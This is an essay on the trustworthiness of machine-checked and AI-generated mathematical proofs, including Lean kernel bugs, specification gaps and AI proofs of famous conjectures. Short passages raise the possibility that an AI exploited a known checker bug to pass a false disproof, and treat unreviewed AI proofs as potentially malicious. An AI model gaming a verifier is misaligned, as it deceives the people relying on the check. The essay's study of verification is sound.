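The 99% figure meant that a dozen experts had looked for years without finding a mistake and had then stopped; no one can calculate such a figure. Ordinary papers often get much less attention. Fukui cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Referees can still be very good at finding mistakes. In 1993, Nick Katz's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the gap took a year to repair. Katz could find it because he could read the argument,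 but no referee could read the three gigabytes of calculations in the Kepler proof.

Hales wanted more certainty than the referees' 99%. In 2003, with the review stalled, he started a project called Flyspeck to formalize the whole proof, including the calculations. The project was finished in August 2014, and the paper describing it came out in 2017. Fukui considers Flyspeck the first case of a machine certifying a proof that referees could not.

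### Proof as a social process

In the same year as Tymoczko's paper, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked a different use of formal proof. Some of their colleagues hoped to make software as reliable as mathematics by proving that programs were correct. The three replied that mathematics is reliable because of what people do with proofs. Mathematicians read them, doubt them, simplify them and use them in other work, and they come to trust a theorem that survives this. As *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) summarizes the argument, proofs about programs are long, mechanical and unreadable, so no one puts them through this process.

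Human checking can be slow, and mathematicians believed Kempe's flawed proof for 11 years. But because they could read it, Heawood was able to find the mistake, and others were able to keep Kempe's swaps and build the eventual proof on them.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restated the argument after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. They raise three objections to relying on machine-checked proofs: specification, regress and utility.

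They use *specification* to mean stating in a formal language what the proof is supposed to prove. An AI system that gets a definition slightly wrong can produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Their example is Euler's formula, which the four color proof uses. In the 1750s Euler thought it held for every solid with flat faces, but it fails for a picture frame, where the total is 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, where it is 4. Mathematicians needed another century to work out which solids the formula applies to. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* adds that no machine can fully take over specification. To check that a formal statement matches an informal question, a machine would need a formal version of the question, and then someone would have to check that version. At some point a person has to judge whether the formal statement expresses what people wanted to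 ask.

This objection is sound, but some statements are much easier to judge than others. Gonthier notes that schoolchildren can understand the four color theorem and that stating it precisely takes only basic topology. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems because the definitions will never be settled. Gonthier and Hales had each completed a formal proof of such a theorem years earlier.

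The *regress* objection is that the checker itself needs checking. Fallible people wrote the proof assistant, and it runs on other software that could also be faulty. In 2026 people found bugs that had let the proof assistant Lean accept false proofs. But referees need checking too, and a proof assistant has the advantage that strangers can repeat its check with different software.

Under *utility*, DeMillo and Lipton assume that the statement and the checker are both perfect and ask what use an unreadable proof would be. Mathematicians would learn only that the theorem is true, and would get no technique to apply elsewhere. This is the objection that better checking cannot answer. Still, knowing that a theorem is true can be useful. If the Riemann hypothesis had such a proof, anyone who had shown that a result follows from it would know that the result is true. DeMillo and Lipton reply that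 no one systematically goes through mathematics deleting the word "if". But anyone who needs a particular result can delete the "if" from that one.

They also propose that a company that thinks its AI has solved an important problem should send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain the proof and take questions from the floor. This is a good way to test whether anyone understands the result, but it doesn't reliably show whether the result is true. Kempe could presumably have given a very good talk about his flawed proof.

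Fukui thinks De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right in 1979 that accepting a proof is a social process but wrong about how that process would develop. When a machine checks the steps, people can spend their time arguing about whether the formal statement is the right one and, afterward, about what the proof means.

### Whether an unintelligible derivation is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tymoczko, who accepted the four color proof and changed the definition of proof. They hold that a derivation no one can understand isn't a proof. In their view, a proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check the proof themselves. Historically, proofs also contained ideas that experts could share. A formal derivation that only a machine can follow gives mathematicians neither a reason they can check for themselves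 nor ideas they can share.

Duede's earlier paper with Davey contains a good answer to the first point. Suppose an AI model produces a proof too long for anyone to read. No one can follow how the model works, so relying on its output alone would be like trusting a genius whose reasoning is a mystery. A good track record would be a reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey don't think it would amount to mathematical knowledge. But if the proof passes a checker that people understand, one that goes from step to step as a person would, they know that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true. They have relied on the checker in the way Burge thinks Appel and Haken relied on their computer, without taking anyone's word for the result.

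Both of Duede's positions can be right if a checked derivation is enough for knowing a theorem but not for proving it in the full sense. The dispute is then partly about the word "proof" and partly about what mathematicians lose when all they have is a checked derivation. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who held that most of what mathematicians learn from a proof comes from its methods and its links to other problems, with the theorem as a kind of summary. Someone who thinks checking settles whether a theorem is true can also accept Rav's view.

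*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that a sound AI proof has value only insofar as it stimulates human mathematicians. This seems too strong, because even the single bit of information that a theorem is true can be worth having.

De Toffoli and Duede's standard also needs to be clearer about the older cases. Appel and Haken had a proof of the four color theorem in 1976 if people only need to be able to share and discuss the ideas, but the theorem still has no proof if people must be able to check every step for themselves.

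### The strategy and the cases

The four color proof does well on most of the tests for understanding. People can explain its key idea and say what would change on a different surface. On a doughnut, Euler's formula gives 0 instead of 2, so the average number of sides per region can be exactly six, and the argument that some region has five or fewer sides no longer works. Some maps on a doughnut need seven colors.

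In March 2026 a team that included Carsten Thomassen and Mikkel Thorup posted another computer proof that uses the same strategy, with 8,202 clusters. They wanted clusters that a program could reduce many at a time, so they searched parts of the map that earlier authors had ignored. Coloring a map with n regions takes about n² steps with the 1997 method and about n log n with the new one. For a million regions, the new method takes roughly twenty million steps instead of a trillion. The team is now trying the same techniques on maps drawn on doughnut-shaped surfaces. People do badly only at finding planted errors, because no one would notice a wrong entry among millions of cases without a computer.

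Gamburd is almost right to conclude that in both the four color and the Kepler proofs a human being still understood why the theorem was true. The strategy explains why it is enough for every cluster to pass the check, but no one can say why they all pass, except that a computer tried them. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomassen is still looking for a simpler explanation and a proof without a computer.

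Even so, understanding the strategy gave people a lot of control. They knew what each calculation was for and what a failure would mean. They could discard Appel and Haken's program and clusters and start again with their own, as Robertson and his colleagues did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, came as code with no written argument. People could rerun the check within a day, but they did not yet understand the proof well enough to rebuild it.

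## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

People trust the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepts it. When Lean accepts a proof, users can be almost certain that the formal statement follows from a few standard axioms. But they have to judge for themselves whether that statement matches the one they had in mind.

### Statements, proof terms and the kernel

A mathematician who uses Lean first states the theorem in an unambiguous formal language. The proof is a separate object, called a *proof term*, which works like a program.

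In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true," someone has to write a program that swaps the two halves of any such pair. Lean checks that the program always returns a pair of the right kind, much as many programming languages check that a program doesn't multiply a number by a word.

Proof terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so mathematicians and AI systems use *tactics*, which are programs that search for proof terms. The *kernel*, the small core program that decides whether each step is valid, checks the finished term, so it doesn't matter how anyone found it. MIT lecture notes therefore call both tactics and AI-generated code "untrusted search." A bad tactic can waste time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

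Every proof also rests on axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a mathematician pick an object from any collection that isn't empty, even without a rule for choosing it. The third lets her treat different objects as one when she has chosen to ignore their differences, as people do with 1:00 and 13:00 on a 12-hour clock.

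A Lean user can add any other axiom, including the theorem she is supposed to prove, so Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the proof uses *sorry*, a placeholder for a missing piece of proof. In 2025 a reader noticed that some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, were wrong. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that sometimes inserted *sorry* without warning. Niels Voss recalls the case in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users started by Rute (2025), and adds that the list of axioms would have revealed the problem.

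Lean's logic could contain a contradiction, but this is unlikely. Earlier work had shown that the logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals," which are infinite sizes too large for the usual axioms to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthened this result by showing that Lean and this set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Mathematicians have studied such theories for decades without finding a contradiction, so mistakes are much more likely to come from the software.

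### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In the summer of 2026 the software did fail. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the numbers are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (De Moura, 2026), traces the error to how the kernel handles data structures that contain collections of themselves, such as a family tree in which each person has a list of smaller family trees. The kernel builds a simpler version of such a structure. Any part of the original description that played no role in the structure dropped out of the simpler version, so the kernel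 never checked it. Kumar's disproof had an invalid piece in one of these unchecked parts.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same method would have "proved" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report, and de Moura published the postmortem on August 1.

Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) had already noted that an earlier proof of Lean's soundness no longer applied directly to the current version, partly because of these nested structures. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), a week before the Collatz fix the developers had repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model.

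People can guard against kernel bugs by checking a proof again with a kernel that someone else wrote. This didn't help with Kumar's disproof, which also passed nanoda, an independent kernel, because the version he used had an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

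In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checking. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down too. The postmortem, published two days later, contained evidence against this view. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. The researcher found these mistakes by deliberately searching for them, not in a published proof, so Paulson may still be right about the past. But they show that a second kernel can catch real bugs if its code is not copied from the first. Another kernel,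 lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for these structures was a port of the official code.

Lean's developers have since made such failures less likely. Lean now comes with four extra kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent. It needs some assumption of this kind because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this sort can't prove its own consistency. Users don't have to trust Claude's programming, because the official kernel has checked the proof about con-leche. A mistake in con-leche's logic would matter only if the official kernel had also accepted a false proof about it. The compiler that turns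 con-leche into a running program could still be faulty, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language, Rust, with a proof that it follows the same method.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 Lean checkers. He reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### What people still have to trust

The Lean manual tells users to choose their checks based on whether a proof's author is honest but might make mistakes, or is malicious and might try to fool the software. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

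Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows how easily a reader can be misled. One line of code redefines the plus sign as multiplication, and Lean then accepts a proof that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is right to accept it, because the statement now means 1 × 0 = 0, and the list of axioms looks normal. Readers who see only the last line will think that Lean has proved something absurd.

The manual recommends stronger checks as the stakes rise:

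| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches gaps in the proof itself and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Catches placeholders and invented axioms, including those in earlier theorems that the proof uses |
| Replay of the stored proof | Catches theorems that got into the file without passing through the kernel |
| Comparator, with several kernels | Catches altered definitions, hostile code and bugs that affect only some of the kernels |

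The tool Comparator checks a submitted proof against a "challenge file," in which someone trustworthy has written the statement without its proof. It builds the proof in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, then checks that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the challenge file exactly. The proof must use only permitted axioms, and every kernel must accept it. Rute's trick fails this test because the plus sign in the challenge file still means addition.

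Someone who has done all this still relies on Lean's logic, comparator and its sandbox, the person who wrote the challenge file, and the kernels not all sharing a bug. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw could be a software bug or a subtly wrong statement.

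### Buzzard's questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the Xena blog, thinks readers should ask four questions before believing that AI-written Lean code proves a theorem. Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper? Does the code compile? Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to? Does a second kernel also accept the proof?

Compiling a short proof is routine, but compiling a long one can be a serious obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A swarm of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, but his computer quickly ran out of memory.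 He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

In principle, anyone can recheck a Lean proof, but here the checker had to borrow a computer from the company whose work he was checking. Lean projects are also getting longer. De Moura mentions one with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of rechecking with outside kernels doesn't scale to projects of this size.

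Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem takes a different kind of work. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They mean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

This mistake would do little harm, because no one could prove the statement and people would recheck it after failing. Other mistakes are worse. Suppose someone tries to repair the statement by requiring a to be positive, but types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem now makes a claim about no numbers. That alone makes it true, and any kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

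Both examples show a *specification gap*, a difference between the statement a machine checked and the claim people meant or needed. A failed proof attempt may reveal a gap that makes the statement false, but not one that makes it too easy to prove. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Boris Alexeev called such mistakes the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. The same gap exists outside mathematics. In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested a file-compression program that comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That proof does not cover what happens to a damaged file.

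The website Artificial Wasteland asked Buzzard's questions about 26 of its own Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and in others the list of axioms had changed for harmless reasons. But thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one small site, but nearly all of its problems were in things a kernel doesn't check.

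### The 722 papers

Buzzard wrote his post in response to OpenAI's release, on October 6, 2026, of 722 papers covering 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

Accounts differ on how many of the 722 papers had Lean code. Buzzard puts the share at around 45%, or about 325 papers, but he also writes of 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be only 40% of 722. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 42%. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counts 162 checked manuscripts, or 22% of the papers. Quanta Magazine reports about a third.

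Some of these figures probably count problems and others papers. The 162 manuscripts would be 44% of the 372 problems, close to both Buzzard's 45% and Leech's 42%. The 290 may then count individual papers or theorems. Additions since October could explain some of the remaining differences. By any of these counts, most of the papers came without Lean code.

Even when a paper comes with Lean code, Lean may not have checked its main result. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper instead of the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in its own right. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper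 on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the Lean proofs were finished. A reader who sees "Lean" next to a title could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem. If she picked ten of the 290 at random, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that the code stated the main theorem in all ten.

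The papers without Lean code carried a more ordinary risk of error. OpenAI itself warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics. Lean would presumably have rejected the sign error behind the three withdrawals. This is good evidence that formal checking is useful, but it doesn't show how many errors remain in the unformalized papers.

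For the papers with Lean code, the main remaining task is to check that the formal statements match the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that no one had yet confirmed this. A month later Buzzard found that people had still not checked systematically, though he had no reason to expect the checks to fail.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

Some statements are easy to check. One of OpenAI's papers presents a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Human experts have reviewed Mathlib's definitions. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging the statement.

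Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder test because it also involves a proof. In November 2026 the startup Axiom announced that its AI system had formalized this theorem, whose original proof no referee ever read in full. The theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The statement takes only a few lines, but the file that contains it draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked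 these definitions carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. If a typo had turned the definition of one sporadic group into that of some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof.

That argument doesn't cover every mistake. If an error made one definition so loose that every group satisfied it, the classification would be true but worthless. Axiom's system seems to have worked through the actual proof, since it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers along the way. A more direct safeguard is to prove known facts about each definition. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives any other number is wrong. Joseph Myers, who also took part in the discussion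 of standards, wanted each definition to have enough basic theorems of this kind to justify it before it goes into Mathlib.

It also helps if the statement is famous. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer thought people had already scrutinized Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly. Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in an ordinary preprint is much harder to check, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version matches it. Most results in a release of hundreds of papers are more like ordinary lemmas than like the Riemann hypothesis.

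### A thousand specifications

Even a small error rate matters when people rely on many statements. Suppose they rely on 1,000 formal statements, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong in some way that matters. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so at least one is probably wrong.

With 100 statements, the chance that all are right would be about 90%. To be 99% sure that all 1,000 were right, people would have to reduce the error rate per statement to about one in 100,000. No one has measured the real rate for careful work, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates.

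Errors are unlikely to be independent, because many statements share definitions. In the extreme case, all 1,000 statements depend on a single definition that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. There is then a 99.9% chance that every statement is right and a 0.1% chance that every statement is wrong. The average number of wrong statements is one, the same as if each statement had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. Shared definitions are easier to review, but a mistake in one affects more statements.

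If theorem B uses theorem A, Lean's kernel checks B against the formal statement of A, whatever anyone thinks A means. A long chain of theorems inside Lean therefore doesn't multiply the risk of misinterpretation. Someone who cares only about B needs to read just its statement and definitions, even if the proof uses a million lemmas. The risk builds up when people take results out of Lean, as when a mathematician cites a theorem by name in a paper or an engineer builds on what she takes it to mean. Each result used this way needs its own interpretation, which the kernel can't provide.

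### A proof that conveys nothing else

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman has an objection that applies even if the kernels are right and the statement is exactly what people meant. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes theorems Lean has verified, but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority. That is a little unfair to people who can compile the code and inspect the checker, but it describes nearly everyone else, especially when the code needs 500 gigabytes of memory.

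Friedman borrows an idea from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean fills the skeptic's role by accepting nothing without proof. But a human skeptic usually learns something from the dialogue. Friedman repeats the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line can't cross a circle at more than two points. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses at three, and when they fail, they begin to see why it can't be done.

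In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson designed a dialogue in which the skeptic ends up convinced and learns nothing else. It is an example of a *zero-knowledge proof*. Imagine a map with 100 borders between its regions. Four colors are always enough for a map, but Alice claims that three are enough for this one, and that she has found a way to do it. She wants to convince Bob and keep her coloring secret. (Computer scientists replace the map with a graph, which has a dot for each region and a line, called an edge, for each border.)

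Alice shuffles her three colors at random, so all the red regions might become blue, all the blue ones green and all the green ones red. She writes each region's new color on a slip of paper and locks each slip in its own box. Bob picks one of the 100 borders at random. Alice unlocks the boxes for the two regions on either side, and Bob checks that their colors are different. Then Alice reshuffles the colors and locks up new slips, and Bob again picks a border at random.

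If three colors are not enough, then however Alice fills the boxes, at least one border must have the same color on both sides. Bob has at least a 1% chance of picking such a border, so Alice gets through a round with probability at most 0.99. Her chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Bob can make this chance as small as he likes by asking for more rounds.

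But Bob has learned nothing about how to color the map. In each round he sees two different colors, and the shuffling makes every such pair equally likely. He could have produced the same record on his own by picking two different colors at random for each border. He also can't compare one round with another, because red in one may be green in the next.

Computers use encryption instead of boxes, and the method works for much more than maps. The question of whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most a given length can be turned into a question about coloring a graph with three colors. So a company could in principle convince everyone that it had a Lean proof of a famous conjecture without showing them any of it, though the graph would be enormous and this particular protocol would need an impractical number of rounds.

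Unlike Bob's record of the 1,000 rounds, a Lean proof contains every step, even if no one can follow it. Mathematicians can search it for useful lemmas, or ask an AI system to shorten and explain it. They can also pass it on to other people, who can run the check themselves. Bob's record wouldn't convince anyone else, because he and Alice could have agreed on the borders in advance.

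## Proofs that are unread and proofs that are unreadable

A published proof can go without a human reader for several reasons. It may be *unread*, if a competent person could get through it but no one has yet. It may be *overlong*, if no one could absorb it in a lifetime, even though every part may be ordinary. Or it may be *ungraspable*, if its ideas are beyond any human mind, however much time and help people have. An unread proof needs readers, and an overlong one needs someone to shorten it. Only an ungraspable proof would permanently limit what people can understand.

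Gamburd separates unread proofs from unreadable ones, but he uses "unreadable" both for proofs that are too long and for proofs that people cannot grasp. Such proofs have too many cases, too many interconnections or too alien a structure for anyone to understand in one lifetime.

### What would count as evidence

People can find out whether a proof is unread by asking around, and whether it is too long to read by estimating how much a specialist could read in a career. A specialist who read 20 pages of prose or 200 lines of Lean a day, 250 days a year, would get through 200,000 pages or two million lines in 40 years. That pace is generous for hard mathematics.

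This measures one written proof, though, and the theorem may have a much shorter one. Some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If a formula could give the longest proof that a statement of a given length might need, a computer could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so no such formula exists. But their result doesn't identify which theorems lack a short proof, and no one has shown that the Riemann hypothesis lacks one.

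It is much harder to show that a proof is ungraspable, because that means no one will ever understand it. The best evidence would be that able people had worked on it for years with a patient machine tutor and still failed the tests for understanding, while the machine kept using the same idea to solve new problems. The machine's success matters because some proofs may contain no idea to grasp. One possible example, which Gamburd borrows from the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, is a computer's thirty-line proof that a single axiom is enough to define a group. Readers can't follow any two lines in a row, perhaps because the proof is only the record of a successful search.

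### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can *blow up*, with its velocity becoming infinite after a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can occur. The theorem uses an outside force acting on the fluid, which the problem allows. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force under which no smooth solution lasts forever.

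According to Gamburd, about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The agents produced a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the researchers' role to a bumblebee's, carrying information between different groups. When Gamburd wrote, not long afterward, no one had publicly said that they had read the whole text, though a specialist could do so in about two weeks. Reading the Lean code would take her about 12 years.

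The text and the code may not contain the same proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. Someone who spent two weeks on the written proof would then understand it, but the proof that Lean checked would still be unread.

People can still explain a good deal, because the strategy is older than OpenAI's proof. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups for simpler equations with pencil and paper. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster extended this work with a lot of help from AI. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes the approach as repeatedly adding small, localized ripples to an existing flow. The slower flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and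 then a finer ripple is added. The ripples barely affect the slower flow in return. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao over the phone, which Gamburd says took half an hour. Gamburd regards OpenAI's proof as a derivative of this human work.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He noted that a solution would be of little direct use to engineers and weather forecasters, who already simulate fluids well without one.

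Mathematicians have kept working on the problem. On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster, again using AI heavily, released a proof of a stronger result, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that people can technically read this proof and that its general strategy is clear. The strategy is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies close by. Tao thinks the paper still needs proper writing, but people now have a clear strategy for proving the stronger theorem, whether or not anyone reads OpenAI's 166 pages.

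### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s where the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. If true, this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can be from the standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. The hypothesis would guarantee that the error at this size is no more than about 1.1 million, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

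Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026, that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the line of attack, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

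Alpöge says the argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The method relies on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting a root again each time it repeats. If someone builds one with a tenfold root at every point she wants to count, there are at most 100 such points.

Mathematicians detect repeated roots with derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The proof instead imitates each repetition with a *theta lift*, an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with working out that handling the primes up to X takes a chain of about √X theta lifts.

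The Lean and Mathlib organizations certified the proof the next day. The statement was easy to check because experts had already vetted the one in Mathlib. To guard against malicious code, the organizations ran the proof checkers on an inert export of the proof, which nothing hidden in the source files could affect. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations that the main theorems depend on. Nanoda took 28 minutes in the run recorded in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), while a person reading 200 lines a day would need 340 years to read the proof.

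### How long the proof is

Alpöge released no paper. In his announcement he said that a written version had come to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such unreadable "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he wrote on X that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his reason for making the document as long as he could, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway", and gives its real length as 60,000 pages.

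Alpöge's two statements are compatible, since he could have padded a document to more than 250,000 pages as a joke. Either way, 250,000 pages is not the length of the argument. The 60,000 figure is more plausible for an unpadded version, though Landymore gives it in his own words rather than quoting Alpöge. We can't tell from either number how long a good explanation would be, and Alpöge bets that most of the material is unnecessary. Theorem 1 of the document, for example, began by noting that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

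The best evidence about length came on November 25, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition and a readable one. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition. At the reading speeds assumed above, the various texts compare as follows:

| Text | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
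| OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof | 166 pages | 8 working days |
| OpenAI's Lean proof | 616,000 lines | 12 years |
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17 million lines | 340 years |
| Alpöge's prose version, by Landymore's figure | 60,000 pages | 12 years |
| Shortened Lean proof, readable edition | 300,000 lines | 6 years |
| Shortened Lean proof, compact edition | 76,000 lines | 1.5 years |

On November 20, the only available proof of the Riemann hypothesis was overlong. Five days later, there was one that a determined specialist could read. Most of the first proof's length came from how Alpöge and Claude wrote it and was not needed to prove the theorem.

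Gamburd compares belief in an unread proof to holding a promissory note, which anyone with the right training could redeem by reading the proof. Belief in an unreadable proof is more like an article of faith. By this standard, the shortened proof made belief in the Riemann hypothesis much less like faith. But someone can read every line without understanding it, and shorter code is not always clearer. The readable edition, for example, is about four times as long as the compact one.

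### What people can explain so far

On November 24 The Register quoted Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Several people have been trying to find out, most of them with the help of AI.

Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, is 265 pages long. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It doesn't prove the main inequality, but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can learn why the inequality would be enough, but has to rely on the Lean check to accept that it is true. The four color proof also leaves a part to a computer, but that part is routine case checking, while the unexplained part of this proof seems to contain the most important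 new ideas.

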